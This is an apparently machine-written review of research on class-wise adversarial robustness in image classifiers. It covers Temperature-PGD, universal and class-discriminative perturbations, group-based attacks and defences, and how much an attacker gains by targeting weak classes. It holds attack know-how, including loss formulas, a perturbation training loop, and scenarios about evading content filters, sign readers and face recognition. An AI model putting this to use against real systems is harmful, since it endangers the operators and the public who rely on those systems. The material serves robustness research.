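Each column of the matrix shows which pictures the model wrongly assigns to one class. Medi and colleagues turned the columns into a class false positive score. For a model f and pictures x_i with true classes y_i, the score of class c_j is

$$\mathrm{CFPS}(c_j) = \frac{\left|\{x_i : f(x_i) = c_j,\; y_i \neq c_j\}\right|}{\left|\{x_i : f(x_i) \neq y_i\}\right|}$$

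A class's score is the number of pictures the model wrongly assigns to that class, divided by the model's total number of errors. A high score means the class is weak as a target, because the model easily mistakes pictures of other classes for it. The ten CIFAR-10 scores add up to 1, so their average is 0.1 however many errors the model makes. To compare two models, an attacker would have to multiply each score by that model's total number of errors.

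On clean images, airplane and cat had the highest scores in Medi and colleagues' robust networks. Bird, deer and dog had low accuracy but also low scores. Under PGD, the networks classified deer correctly least often and most often mistook other classes for cat.

A class can have many of its pictures misclassified while few others are mistaken for it only if the confusion matrix is asymmetric. In a symmetric matrix, each class has as many false positives as false negatives, so the false positive score would rank the classes in the same order as their error rates. The matrices of Benz and colleagues and of Tian and colleagues were close to symmetric, and it isn't clear why Medi and colleagues' networks differ.

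Medi and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts how often targeted attacks succeed. They ran targeted PGD against one ResNet-50 with a budget of 2/255, and the attack succeeded more often with "cat" as the target than with "deer". This is consistent with the score, but the test compared only two classes in one network, at a quarter of the usual budget.

A score based on untargeted errors can also miss wrong answers that a targeted attack could reach. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) measures those directly. For each pair of source and target classes, it defines the risk as the probability that an allowed change can move a picture from the source class to the target class. Averaging this over all source classes gives the risk for a target class.

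These risks can vary widely between targets, at least in networks without adversarial training. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked CIFAR-100 classifiers using perturbations made with CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Against a ResNet, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time with "bicycle" as the target and 14.6% with "road". Bicycle was the easiest of the five targets tested and road the hardest for all five networks, so an attacker could probably have guessed both from a substitute model.

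### Stronger attacks and weak classes

Ordinary PGD is enough to attack the chosen class, but the strength of the attack matters too. Tian and colleagues argued that replacing a weak attack with a strong one helps mainly against weak classes. Their figures for the network trained by Mądry's method allow a check. The last column gives the points lost as a share of the robust accuracy under FGSM:

| Class | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Points lost | Share lost |
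|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 41.5% | 25.3% | 16.2 | 39% |
| Deer | 54.2% | 36.7% | 17.5 | 32% |
| Bird | 51.9% | 39.1% | 12.8 | 25% |
| Frog | 73.9% | 57.4% | 16.5 | 22% |
| Dog | 49.4% | 38.6% | 10.8 | 22% |
| Ship | 78.5% | 63.1% | 15.4 | 20% |
| Horse | 72.5% | 59.5% | 13.0 | 18% |
| Truck | 78.5% | 66.8% | 11.7 | 15% |
| Airplane | 73.7% | 63.8% | 9.9 | 13% |
| Automobile | 81.2% | 71.6% | 9.6 | 12% |

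Cats lose 16.2 points and automobiles 9.6, but among the classes in between, the weaker ones don't always lose more. Frogs and ships, both robust classes, lose more points than birds and dogs. On average, the four weak classes lose 14.3 points and the other six lose 12.7.

The claim holds up better when losses are measured as a share of the images that FGSM left correctly classified. PGD defeats the network on 39% of those images for cats and 12% for automobiles. Tian and colleagues explain that many images of weak classes lie close to a decision boundary, where a better search can still find a perturbation that crosses it.

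The other defences give a similar but weaker result. In all of them, cats lost more points than automobiles when the attack changed from FGSM to PGD. In the HE network, though, cats lost 7.7 points, exactly the average for all classes.

Switching from transfer attacks to query-based attacks makes a larger difference. In the network trained by Mądry's method, the switch lowered robust accuracy by 36.9 percentage points for cats and 10.0 for automobiles. An attacker who has found a weak class therefore has good reason to use queries.

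### Temperature-PGD

Tian and colleagues then designed an attack meant to widen the gap between classes. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For pictures near a decision boundary, the network often spreads its confidence over several classes. Tian and colleagues thought that PGD then fails to find an effective direction. Temperature-PGD divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. If z_k is the logit of class k, the rescaled probability of that class is

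$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. The rest is ordinary PGD, with the loss computed from these probabilities.

A temperature below 1 increases the differences between the probabilities. It doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so the rescaling affects the attacker's search but not the model's prediction.

Tian and colleagues tried 1/T at 2, 5, 10 and 50 and reported the best result for each defence, plus a second setting for HE. (They count the classes from 0, so cat is their "class 3".) The last three columns give the change in robust accuracy from 20-step PGD to 20-step Temperature-PGD, in points:

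| Defence | 1/T | Average, PGD | Average, Temperature-PGD | Cat | Deer | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 2 | 52.1% | 51.8% | −0.1 | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| TRADES | 5 | 56.3% | 54.6% | −3.2 | −5.0 | −0.6 |
| MART | 5 | 58.2% | 54.3% | −9.1 | −10.2 | −0.9 |
| HE | 5 | 60.7% | 57.3% | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| HE | 50 | 60.7% | 50.4% | −16.9 | −24.9 | −7.5 |

The attack hardly affects the network trained with Mądry's method. HE's average robust accuracy falls by 10.3 points, from the highest of the four defences to the lowest.

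Most of the apparent differences between defences disappear when an attacker uses Temperature-PGD on images of cats. Under PGD, the MART network's accuracy on cats is ten percentage points higher than that of the network trained by Mądry's method. Under Temperature-PGD, accuracy on cats is 26.3% for MART, 25.2% for Mądry's method and 26.2% for TRADES, but only 17.6% for HE.

### Does Temperature-PGD exploit weak classes?

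Temperature-PGD does not select a class. It uses the same temperature T for every image in a test, and its formula does not depend on how robust a class is. Its success could therefore mean that ordinary PGD was a poor test of some of these defences, rather than that the attack exploits weak classes.

The gradient of the loss L for a picture x of class y shows what the rescaling does:

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x\left(z_k - z_y\right)$$

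Each term pushes the picture towards one wrong class, with weight p_k. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factor 1/T has no effect, but the temperature still matters because it changes the weights. PGD pushes towards all nine wrong classes when their probabilities are nearly equal, and concentrates on the most likely one when it dominates, much as a targeted attack would.

Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. With 1/T = 1, only 16% of the total weight goes to "dog", although it is by far the nearest wrong answer. With 1/T = 5, its share is 48%, and with 1/T = 50 it is almost 100%.

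Logits this small are normal for HE. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) rescale the network's features and the weights of its last layer to length 1, so each logit is the cosine of an angle and lies between −1 and 1. With ten classes, the highest probability such a network can give is 45%. Pang and colleagues multiply the cosines by 15 during training, but ordinary PGD attacks the unscaled outputs. HE's evenly spread probabilities therefore result largely from its design and don't show that its pictures lie especially close to a boundary.

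Pang and colleagues saw the risk and ran PGD again with their training loss, which includes the factor of 15 and a small margin. Their results and those of Tian and colleagues are for separately trained networks:

| HE network | Attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 60.7% |
| Tian and colleagues | Temperature-PGD, 1/T = 50, 20 steps | 50.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 59.4% |
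| Pang and colleagues | PGD with training loss, 20 steps | 55.3% |
| Pang and colleagues | PGD, 500 steps | 57.6% |
| Pang and colleagues | PGD with training loss, 500 steps | 52.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | AutoAttack | 53.2% |

AutoAttack's figure is about six points below 20-step PGD's, though the comparison is approximate because Pang and colleagues trained a separate network for the AutoAttack test. AutoAttack, a standard evaluation that ignores class robustness, therefore accounts for more than half of the ten-point drop that Tian and colleagues reported. The rest may reflect differences in training. AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack, so a Temperature-PGD result below 53.2% suggests that Tian and colleagues' network was less robust to begin with.

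HE's fall to last place may also be specific to their networks. Under FAB, Pang and colleagues still measured 54.5% with HE and 51.2% without it in the same training.

Researchers had already used rescaling to repair failing attacks, but without considering classes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) examined defensive distillation, which makes the logits so large that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. Dividing the logits by the training temperature is one way to restore the gradient. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a later CIFAR-10 defence, where dividing the logits was enough to make the measurement much more accurate. HE has the opposite problem, with logits that are too small.

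Hitaj and colleagues (2021) used Temperature-PGD a few months before Tian and colleagues did. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, they multiplied a defence's logits by 10 before running PGD, which is Temperature-PGD with 1/T = 10. They showed that ordinary PGD had overestimated the defence's robustness, but didn't mention weak classes as the reason.

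Even the best temperature doesn't give the strongest attack. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested several defences with multipliers from 0.1 to 100. On the paper's own defence, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than any of these multipliers did.

Repairing the evaluation doesn't by itself explain why cats and deer lost so much more than other classes. Large losses seem to go with evenly spread probabilities more than with weakness. Tian and colleagues had found that the networks spread their probabilities most evenly for deer and second most evenly for cat. Bird was the second-weakest class in the HE network under PGD, yet it lost only 7.7 points, less than the average.

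Even attacks that ignore class robustness can lower accuracy more on weak classes than on average. In the 2025 figures given earlier, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered average robust accuracy by 2.9 points for Mądry's method and 3.6 for TRADES, and worst-class robust accuracy by 4.2 and 4.5 points. Running AutoAttack class by class on Tian and colleagues' HE network would show whether Temperature-PGD's effect is any more concentrated on weak classes than AutoAttack's.

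The choice of attack also affects which classes appear weakest. In both the TRADES and HE networks, the second-weakest class is bird under PGD but deer under Temperature-PGD. An attacker who ranks classes with a poor attack may overlook one that a better attack would defeat more often.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to select its source classes by measured robustness. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* states that "skilled adversaries can identify these more vulnerable classes", but uses this to motivate a defence. There may be little to publish, since running an existing attack on one class requires no new method.

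The closest recent work, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), studies attackers who tamper with the training data. The attack plants a hidden trigger in models that label every pixel of an image, and it uses pairs of victim and target classes that a substitute model places close together. The preferred pairs were among the 20 closest in all three substitute models, so the attacker can choose well without access to the real model.

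*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) predicts, without running any attacks, which pictures are easy to attack by altering the training data. It tested 100 CIFAR-10 airplane pictures, with each of the nine other classes as the target wrong answer. In 59% of these 900 cases the attack succeeded in every trial, while in 17% it succeeded less than 40% of the time. If pictures within a class vary as much under PGD, an attacker could gain further by choosing the easiest pictures in the weakest class.

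## How can an attack be aimed at a chosen set of classes?

An attacker who alters pictures one at a time can target chosen classes by leaving pictures of other classes unchanged. Targeting is harder when the same change affects every picture the model receives, for example because the attacker has tampered with a camera. The natural tool in that case is a universal perturbation, a single change that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every picture, and that fools the model on many different inputs. But an ordinary universal perturbation makes the model fail on nearly everything, which an operator soon notices. To stay hidden, the attacker needs a perturbation that makes the model misclassify a few classes while it still works on the rest.

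### One perturbation for some of the classes

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) set out to make such a perturbation in *CD-UAP*, short for "class discriminative universal adversarial perturbation". (This is Chaoning Zhang, not the Hongyang Zhang of TRADES.) When they used the obvious method of training the perturbation only on pictures of the chosen classes, in this case five from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 63.2 points on those five but also by 53.7 points on the other 95.

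They therefore gave the loss two parts, one for pictures of the chosen classes and one for the rest:

$$L_{\text{chosen}} = \max\left(z_c(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq c} z_i(x+\delta),\; 0\right), \qquad L_{\text{rest}} = H\left(f(x+\delta),\, c\right)$$

Here z_i is the logit of class i, c is the class the network predicts for the clean picture, and H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network still gives c a high probability. The attacker minimises αL_chosen + βL_rest, with α = β = 1.

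L_chosen reaches zero once the network misclassifies the picture, which then stops influencing the perturbation. This limits the loss of accuracy on the other 95 classes. Their accuracy fell by 17.3 points with L_chosen, compared with 47.1 points when Zhang and colleagues instead minimised the plain logit z_c, which can always go lower.

The training loop resembles PGD, except that all pictures share one perturbation:

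1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Draw a batch of training pictures, half from the chosen classes and half from the rest.
3. Add δ to every picture and compute the two-part loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and update δ with ADAM, a standard optimiser.
5. Scale δ back to the budget.
6. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

The even split in the second step keeps the larger group from dominating. With five chosen classes out of 100, a random batch contains on average 19 pictures from other classes for each picture from a chosen class. Accuracy on the chosen classes fell by only 8.0 points when the attack used random batches. Weighting the pictures from chosen classes 19 times as heavily worked almost as well as splitting the batch evenly.

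The results below use a budget of 10/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 15/255 on ImageNet:

| Dataset and network | Chosen classes | Accuracy on chosen classes | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 5 of 10 | 90.9% to 9.4% | 92.4% to 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 7 of 10 | 90.8% to 9.5% | 93.6% to 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet56 | 5 of 100 | 65.2% to 16.2% | 70.4% to 53.9% |
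| CIFAR-100, ResNet56 | 20 of 100 | 68.2% to 33.0% | 70.7% to 48.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 3 of 1,000 (aircraft) | 86.0% to 7.3% | 78.3% to 62.2% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 3 of 1,000 (space objects) | 56.7% to 36.7% | 71.6% to 53.1% |

The attack clearly discriminates between classes in most of these cases, although for space objects the two falls in accuracy are nearly equal (20.0 and 18.5 points). Any operator who tracked accuracy would notice the attack in the aircraft test, where average accuracy over all 1,000 classes falls by about 16 points. The three chosen classes account for only about 1.5% of the additional errors. The attack is still far less conspicuous than its all-class version, which changed 90.2% of the same network's predictions.

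The attacker also needs a good copy of the model. A perturbation against aircraft made on VGG16 lowered that network's accuracy on aircraft by 69.3 points, but lowered a ResNet50's by only 2.0. Transfer in the other direction worked better. A perturbation made on ResNet152 lowered VGG16's accuracy by 54.7 points on aircraft and by 25.4 points on all other classes.

### One class, one wrong answer

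The same group then fixed the wrong answer too. The double targeted attack, from Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, uses one perturbation to move a single source class into a single target class, which the paper calls the "sink" class. The training loop and L_rest stay the same. For a source class picture that the network assigns to class p when clean, and a target class t, the first part of the loss becomes

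$$L_{\text{chosen}} = \max\left(z_p - \max_{i \neq p} z_i,\; 0\right) + \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -D\right)$$

with all logits taken on the perturbed picture. The first term drives the picture out of its original class. The second raises the target's logit until it leads every other logit by a margin D. A larger D makes the attack succeed more often, but it also drags more pictures of other classes into the target.

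Benz and colleagues drew ten source-target pairs at random for each of five datasets and used a perturbation budget of 15/255. On CIFAR-10, about 80% of source-class pictures and 22% of other pictures ended up in the target class. On ImageNet, the shares were about 75% and 16%. Traffic signs were the easiest case, perhaps because signs of one type look alike. With one perturbation, the classifier labeled every "end of previous limitation" sign as "end of no passing" but gave that label to only 1.1% of other signs.

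These figures understate the side effects because they leave out pictures of other classes that the perturbation pushed into some third class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes equally common, each normally receives about 0.1% of the predictions, so a class that receives 16% would stand out in even the simplest log of predictions.

The attacker can make the attack more discreet by giving L_rest more weight. In a CIFAR-10 test, raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced the share of other pictures assigned to the target class from 28.0% to 5.1%, but it also reduced the success rate on the source class from 84.6% to 29.4%.

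Benz and colleagues also made a physical version, a round patch inside which pixels may take any value. It made the network classify 96.0% of coffee mug images as "chocolate sauce", but also 41.6% of other images. Their photographs show the patch working on a few real objects, including cases where it changes the source object's label but not another object's. These photographs make the patch look more selective than it was in the larger test.

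### One perturbation per class

A simpler scheme gives every class its own perturbation and ignores what it does to the others. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed these from the network's weights alone, with no training pictures and no iterative search. They removed the network's activation functions and replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. What remains is a linear map Ux + b from pixels to logits, and its row u_i gives the effect of each pixel on the logit of class i. For K classes, the perturbation for class j is

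$$\delta_j = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq j} u_i - u_j\right)$$

Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the average logit of the other classes relative to class j.

The approximation is crude because real networks are not linear, but it works surprisingly often. With a budget of 10/255, the fooling rate (the share of pictures whose predicted class changes) was between 34% and 51% on five ImageNet networks, compared with 8–10% for random perturbations. The computation takes seconds.

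Fooling rates varied widely between classes. On VGG-16, 77 of the 1,000 classes had a rate below 20% and 37 had one above 80%. A class's rate on VGG-16 differed from its rate on ResNet-18 by only 11 percentage points on average, so an attacker could look for the easy classes on a substitute model, much as they could with PGD.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, object that attackers cannot use such perturbations in practice, because they would have to pick the right one for each picture and the true class is unknown when the model is running. Gupta and colleagues had acknowledged the same limitation.

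The objection applies to an attacker who adds noise to a stream of pictures without seeing them, but not to one who controls the object, since whoever puts a sticker on a stop sign knows that it is a stop sign. An attacker who can see the stream could also label each picture with their own classifier, and the labels would usually be right. Gupta and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to get indecent pictures past a filter can add the perturbation for the "indecent" class to every upload, whatever it contains. CD-UAP and the double targeted attack avoid the problem because they add the same perturbation to every picture.

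Even when the attacker knows the class, running PGD on the actual picture is a stronger attack than applying a class-wise perturbation, but it requires the model's parameters and a little time. A ready-made perturbation is useful mainly when there is no time to compute one for that picture.

Benz and colleagues themselves used class-wise perturbations for defence. Universal adversarial training, an earlier method, keeps one perturbation and updates it alongside the network. Their version keeps one per class. In each training step they add to every picture the perturbation for its true class, where the label is of course known, and compute all the gradients at once. They then change the network to lower the loss and the perturbations to raise it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

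| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| Universal, one perturbation | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| Universal, one per class | 93.6% | 93.0% |

Bird, cat, deer and dog stayed weakest against a single perturbation, the same four classes that are weak under PGD. Class-wise training improved all four considerably. But Benz and colleagues tested only universal perturbations, so these gains may not carry over to an attacker who fits the perturbation to each image.

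### From one group of classes to another

Real attackers often have a goal between causing any error and causing one specific error. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who wants to make self-driving cars brake suddenly. The attacker can start with any speed-limit sign and succeeds if the classifier labels it "stop", "no entry", "no vehicles" or a limit of at most half the true one. A 20 km/h sign therefore has three useful target classes, and a 120 km/h sign has seven.

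For a set S of source classes, where each class y in S has its own set T_y of harmful wrong answers, group-based robustness is

$$R = \Pr\left[f(x+\delta) \notin T_y \;\text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \;\middle|\; y \in S\right]$$

If S contains a single class and T_y contains all the others, this is the robust accuracy of that class. The full definition also covers goals that need several successes at once. In the running example, burglars can open a bank vault only by getting a face-recognition system to identify them as three different members of staff. Lin and colleagues list the combinations of true and predicted classes that meet the attacker's goal, and define robustness as the probability that the attacker achieves none of them.

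The usual measures can overstate or understate this risk. Untargeted robustness can overstate it because a 60 sign read as "wild animals" counts as a failure, although that error doesn't help this attacker. Targeted robustness can understate it because it is measured against one randomly chosen wrong answer, whereas this attacker has several to choose from.

To test how closely group-based robustness follows the usual measures, Lin and colleagues trained 100 traffic-sign networks for each combination of architecture and norm, identical except for their random starting weights. Within each combination, group-based robustness had a correlation between −0.4 and 0.4 with each of clean accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness. These networks hardly differ on the usual measures, which tends to weaken any correlation. The experiment shows that the usual measures can't be used to find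 the network with the best group-based robustness among 100 near-identical ones. They may still be more useful for ranking different architectures or training methods.

### Cheaper attacks on a group

The most thorough way to attack a chosen set of classes T is to run a separate targeted attack for each class in T and count the attack as successful if any of them succeeds. With 50 target classes, this takes 50 times as long as a single attack. Running one attack on a target picked at random from T is fast but usually fails.

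Lin and colleagues wrote two losses that handle the whole group in one attack. Leaving out a tiny constant, they are

$$L_{\text{MDMAX}} = \sum_{i \notin T} \max\left(z_i - \max_{t \in T} z_t,\; 0\right)$$

$$L_{\text{MDMUL}} = \sum_{t \in T} \ln \sum_{i \notin T} \max\left(z_i - z_t,\; 0\right)$$

MDMAX uses whichever target class in T currently has the highest logit. Suppose that logit is 3, the true class has 5, one other class outside T has 4, and the rest are below 3. The loss is then (5 − 3) + (4 − 3) = 3, and it reaches zero when the target overtakes both classes. MDMUL uses all the targets together, and one of its logarithms goes to minus infinity as soon as any target has a higher logit than every class outside T.

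On ImageNet with 50 targets and an ℓ∞ budget, the exhaustive search took 281 seconds for ten pictures and MDMAX took 5. Part of this gap arose because the exhaustive search kept running after it had succeeded. When it stopped at the first success, it took 148 seconds per picture, compared with 4 for MDMAX.

The new losses are faster than the exhaustive search but can be less successful. They succeeded between 0.62 and 1.15 times as often on ImageNet, but as little as 0.30 times as often on faces. A defender who measured robustness with them alone could therefore overestimate it badly, and Lin and colleagues used the exhaustive search for their own measurements. The new losses always did better than a random target, by a factor of 7 to 42 on ImageNet.

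The burglars have a further choice, namely who should impersonate whom. Lin and colleagues compared several ways of ordering the attempts:

- **By class.** Run targeted attacks on a separate set of pictures beforehand, record how often each source class can be turned into each target class, and try the easiest pairs first.
- **By picture.** Compute the attack loss for each picture and target, either on the clean picture or after one attack step, and start with the lowest.
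- **By both.** Multiply the loss by one minus the success rate of the class pair.

Of the methods in these works, the first comes closest to choosing classes for their weakness. It needed fewer attempts than random order in every setting: 13–60% as many on faces and 11–89% as many on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget. But every method that used the individual picture did better. The best needed 1–9% as many attempts as random order on ImageNet, and adding class information hardly changed that. So an attacker who already has the pictures learns more from one pass through the network than from a table of weak class pairs.

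The counts exclude the attacks needed to build that table. Lin and colleagues present the saving as fewer failed attempts before an alarm goes off. However, their attackers have full access to the model and could test attacks on their own copy without setting off an alarm, so the method saves them computing time instead.

### Training against a group

An error that doesn't help the attacker may be harmless. If the system mistakes one burglar for another, the vault stays shut. Lin and colleagues built their defence on this. Half of the method is ordinary training on clean pictures of all classes. In the other half, they attack pictures of the source classes with MDMUL and train the network only to keep its answer outside T:

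$$L_{\text{train}} = \kappa \sum_{t \in T} \max\left(z_t - \max_{i \notin T} z_i,\; 0\right)$$

The weight κ balances this against clean accuracy. (Cost matrices, which put a separate price on every possible confusion, take the same idea further.)

They tested it on faces, with five burglars, five members of staff and three impersonations needed. The attack changed only an area shaped like a pair of glasses. All the networks started from the same five epochs (passes through the data) of adversarial training. The figures give the share of trials in which the burglars failed when one burglar could impersonate several people:

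| Choice of burglars and staff | Five epochs | One more epoch of the same training | One epoch of the group defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Fourth | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.52 times compares the first and last columns of the first row. Compared with the network that had the same amount of training, the gain in that row is 2.9 times, and it is smaller for the other three choices. The baseline is also unstable, since one more epoch lowered it from 0.84 to 0.55 in the third row. The defence still did better in all four cases. Average clean accuracy was unaffected, and accuracy on staff fell noticeably only for the first choice, by two pictures out of 38.

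The defender has to know S and T in advance and train a separate network for each choice of them. For classes outside S, the added training uses only clean pictures, so the network's resistance to other attacks may decline, though Lin and colleagues did not measure this.

### Robust models and weak classes

These works differ in what they attacked and in how they picked the classes:

| Attack | Attacked models | Choice of classes |
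|---|---|---|
| CD-UAP | Ordinary training | By class number or by related groups |
| Double targeted attack | Ordinary training | Random pairs |
| Class-wise perturbations, Gupta and colleagues | Ordinary training | Every class in turn |
| Class-wise perturbations, Benz and colleagues | Ordinary training | Every class in turn |
| Group-based attacks | Adversarial training, except one text model | By scenario or at random |

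None of them selected its source classes for weakness. In the double targeted attack, the random draw for CIFAR-10 included cat twice as a target but never as a source. Temperature-PGD doesn't select its source classes either.

Fixed perturbations would probably do little against an adversarially trained model, even on its weakest class. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 lost an average of 1.2 points to a universal perturbation. If one class had taken the whole loss and the others had not changed, that class would have lost 12 points, whereas the cats in Xu and colleagues' network lost 48 to PGD. A perturbation made specially for cats might do better, but Gupta and colleagues found a likely reason why adversarially trained models resist fixed perturbations in a small MNIST experiment. In an ordinary network, the perturbations that fool different pictures point in similar directions, and random combinations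 of the five main directions fooled it 36% of the time. The same procedure fooled an adversarially trained network 1.7% of the time, so a single perturbation is unlikely to work on many pictures. Against a robust model, an attacker therefore has to fit a separate perturbation to each picture of the weak class.

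## How much more damage does an attacker do by choosing the class?

On the network that Xu and colleagues trained, attacking only cats does 1.2 to 1.5 times as much damage per picture as attacking every class, depending on what counts as damage. The gain is much less certain outside benchmark photographs.

### The success rate

Suppose that class k has robust accuracy r_k and that the attacker picks it with probability q_k. The attack's success rate is

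$$S = \sum_k q_k\,(1 - r_k)$$

A published average is this sum with each q_k equal to the class's share of the test set, which on CIFAR-10 means 1/10 for every class. An attacker who can choose freely puts all the probability on the weakest class and gets

$$S_{\max} = \max_k\,(1 - r_k)$$

No mixture of classes does better, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term.

Since S_max can't exceed 100%, choosing the class can multiply the success rate by at most one over the average robust error. This limit is higher for models with better average robustness. For Xu and colleagues' network, with an average robust error of 56.4%, the limit is 1.77. For the TRADES network on CIFAR-100 described earlier, it is 1.34. An attack on that network succeeds on 98.5% of pictures in the weakest class and 74.4% of all pictures, so the ratio is 1.32, close to the limit.

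Two models with nearly the same average robust accuracy can differ more in S_max. In *CFA*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tracked a CIFAR-10 network during adversarial training. Its average robust accuracy peaked at 53.2% in the 108th pass through the training data, when its weakest class had 23.5%. Two passes later, the average was 52.6% and the weakest class had 28.1%. An attacker who picks the weakest class therefore succeeds 4.6 points less often against the later version, although one who picks classes at random succeeds 0.6 points more often.

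The advantage is in errors per altered picture, not in total errors. Suppose Xu and colleagues' network classifies 1,000 pictures, 100 from each class. An attacker who alters all of them gets about 553 errors, and one who alters only the cats gets 83 errors on those cats. Choosing classes therefore helps an attacker who can alter only some of the pictures, and it helps less the more pictures they can alter. With 300 alterations, altering every cat, deer and bird works best, with an average success rate of 75%, or 1.36 times the rate for all classes.

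### Errors with different costs

If an error on class k does harm h_k, the expected harm per altered picture is

$$H = \sum_k q_k\,h_k\,(1 - r_k)$$

The best class to attack is the one with the largest product h_k(1 − r_k), which need not be the weakest class. In Xu and colleagues' network, the attack succeeds on 82.4% of cats and 34.3% of automobiles. Automobiles become the better choice once an error on an automobile costs more than 2.4 times as much as an error on a cat. (If the cost also depends on the wrong answer, a cost matrix replaces the single figure h_k.)

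A fraudster picks the class that pays best, which may not be the class where errors harm the operator most. If the operator computes the maximum of h_k(1 − r_k) from their own losses, the result is therefore the worst case, and a real attacker may do less harm.

### Three ways to count success

Robust error includes the clean error, which Xu and colleagues give as 32.8% for cats and 15.5% on average. Subtracting it leaves the boundary error, which the attack adds. Dividing that by the clean accuracy gives the attack's success rate on pictures that the network first classified correctly:

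| Measure | Cat | All classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error | 82.4% | 56.4% | 1.46 |
| Errors added by the attack | 49.6 points | 40.9 points | 1.21 |
| Success on pictures first classified correctly | 74% | 48% | 1.52 |

These figures come from the paper's text. Its per-class table gives ratios of 1.50, 1.22 and 1.57, so the choice of measure affects the ratio more than the discrepancy between the text and the table does.

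Robust error measures how often the model misclassifies pictures that an attacker has altered. It suits cases where the attacker needs a wrong answer and doesn't care whether the attack caused it, such as trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter.

The added errors are the part of the damage that the attacker causes. They are the right measure for an operator deciding how much to spend on stopping attacks, because the other errors would remain without the attacker. This measure gives the smallest ratio because cats already account for many errors on clean pictures.

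The attack's success rate on correctly classified pictures is the right measure when the attacker starts from an input the system is known to handle, such as a road sign that cars have recognized for months. It also fits an attacker who first checks each clean picture and alters only those the model gets right.

The best class to attack can depend on the measure. In the per-class table, the attack adds 53.9 points of error for deer and 47.9 for cats, because the network recognises far more of the deer than of the cats before the attack. An attacker who wants to cause the most extra errors should choose deer, even though cats are the weakest class by robust error and by the attack's success rate on correctly classified pictures.

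### Attempts per success

If every attempt uses a new picture and succeeds with probability s, the attacker needs 1/s attempts per success on average. Using robust error as s, the attacker needs 1.21 attempts with cats, 1.77 with pictures from all classes and 2.92 with automobiles. Choosing cats instead of pictures from all classes saves a little over half an attempt per success.

An attacker can often make that extra half attempt. Someone uploading pictures to a content filter can try a different picture when one fails. For someone who can test pictures on a copy of the model, choosing the class saves only computing time. Retrying the same picture helps much less than switching to another, since PGD runs from different starting points tend to end at similar losses.

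Retrying is harder when failure has consequences. A person who fails at a staffed entry gate may not get a second chance, and an online account may lock after a few failed attempts.

Choosing the class also matters much more to an attacker who has to succeed every time than to one who can keep trying after a failure. If one success in three independent attempts is enough, an attacker using cats succeeds 99.5% of the time and one using all classes succeeds 92% of the time. If all three attempts have to succeed, the figures are 56% and 18%.

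### From cats to pedestrians

Papers on class-wise robustness usually cite road safety as a reason to study it. Benz and colleagues use the class "human" as an example, Shah and colleagues imagine a driving system that seems robust overall but is "nearly defenseless on pedestrian classes", and Wei and colleagues worry about stop signs. Shah and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Wei and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10. Results on these datasets can't show that pedestrians or stop signs are weak classes for a driving system.

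The class that matters most may be a strong one, in which case the average across classes overstates the risk. In CIFAR-10, automobile is the class most obviously relevant to driving, and it is the most robust (though deer, which drivers also need to see, are among the weakest). An attacker who needs an automobile misread succeeds 34% of the time against Xu and colleagues' network, compared with 56% across all classes.

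An attacker who wants one particular stop sign misread can't choose the class, but one who only wants to cause an accident somewhere in a city can pick among thousands of signs. Pedestrians are harder to use, because it's easier to put stickers on a sign than on a stranger's clothes.

In malware detection and face spoofing, the attacker controls the input, but the attacker's goal largely fixes the input's true class. A malware author always starts from a malicious file and wants the detector to classify it as harmless, so q_k in the formula is 1 for the malicious class, whether or not that class is weak. Suppose a detector has a robust accuracy of 95% on harmless files and 55% on malicious ones. The average is 75%, which suggests that attacks succeed 25% of the time, but the malware author succeeds 45% of the time.

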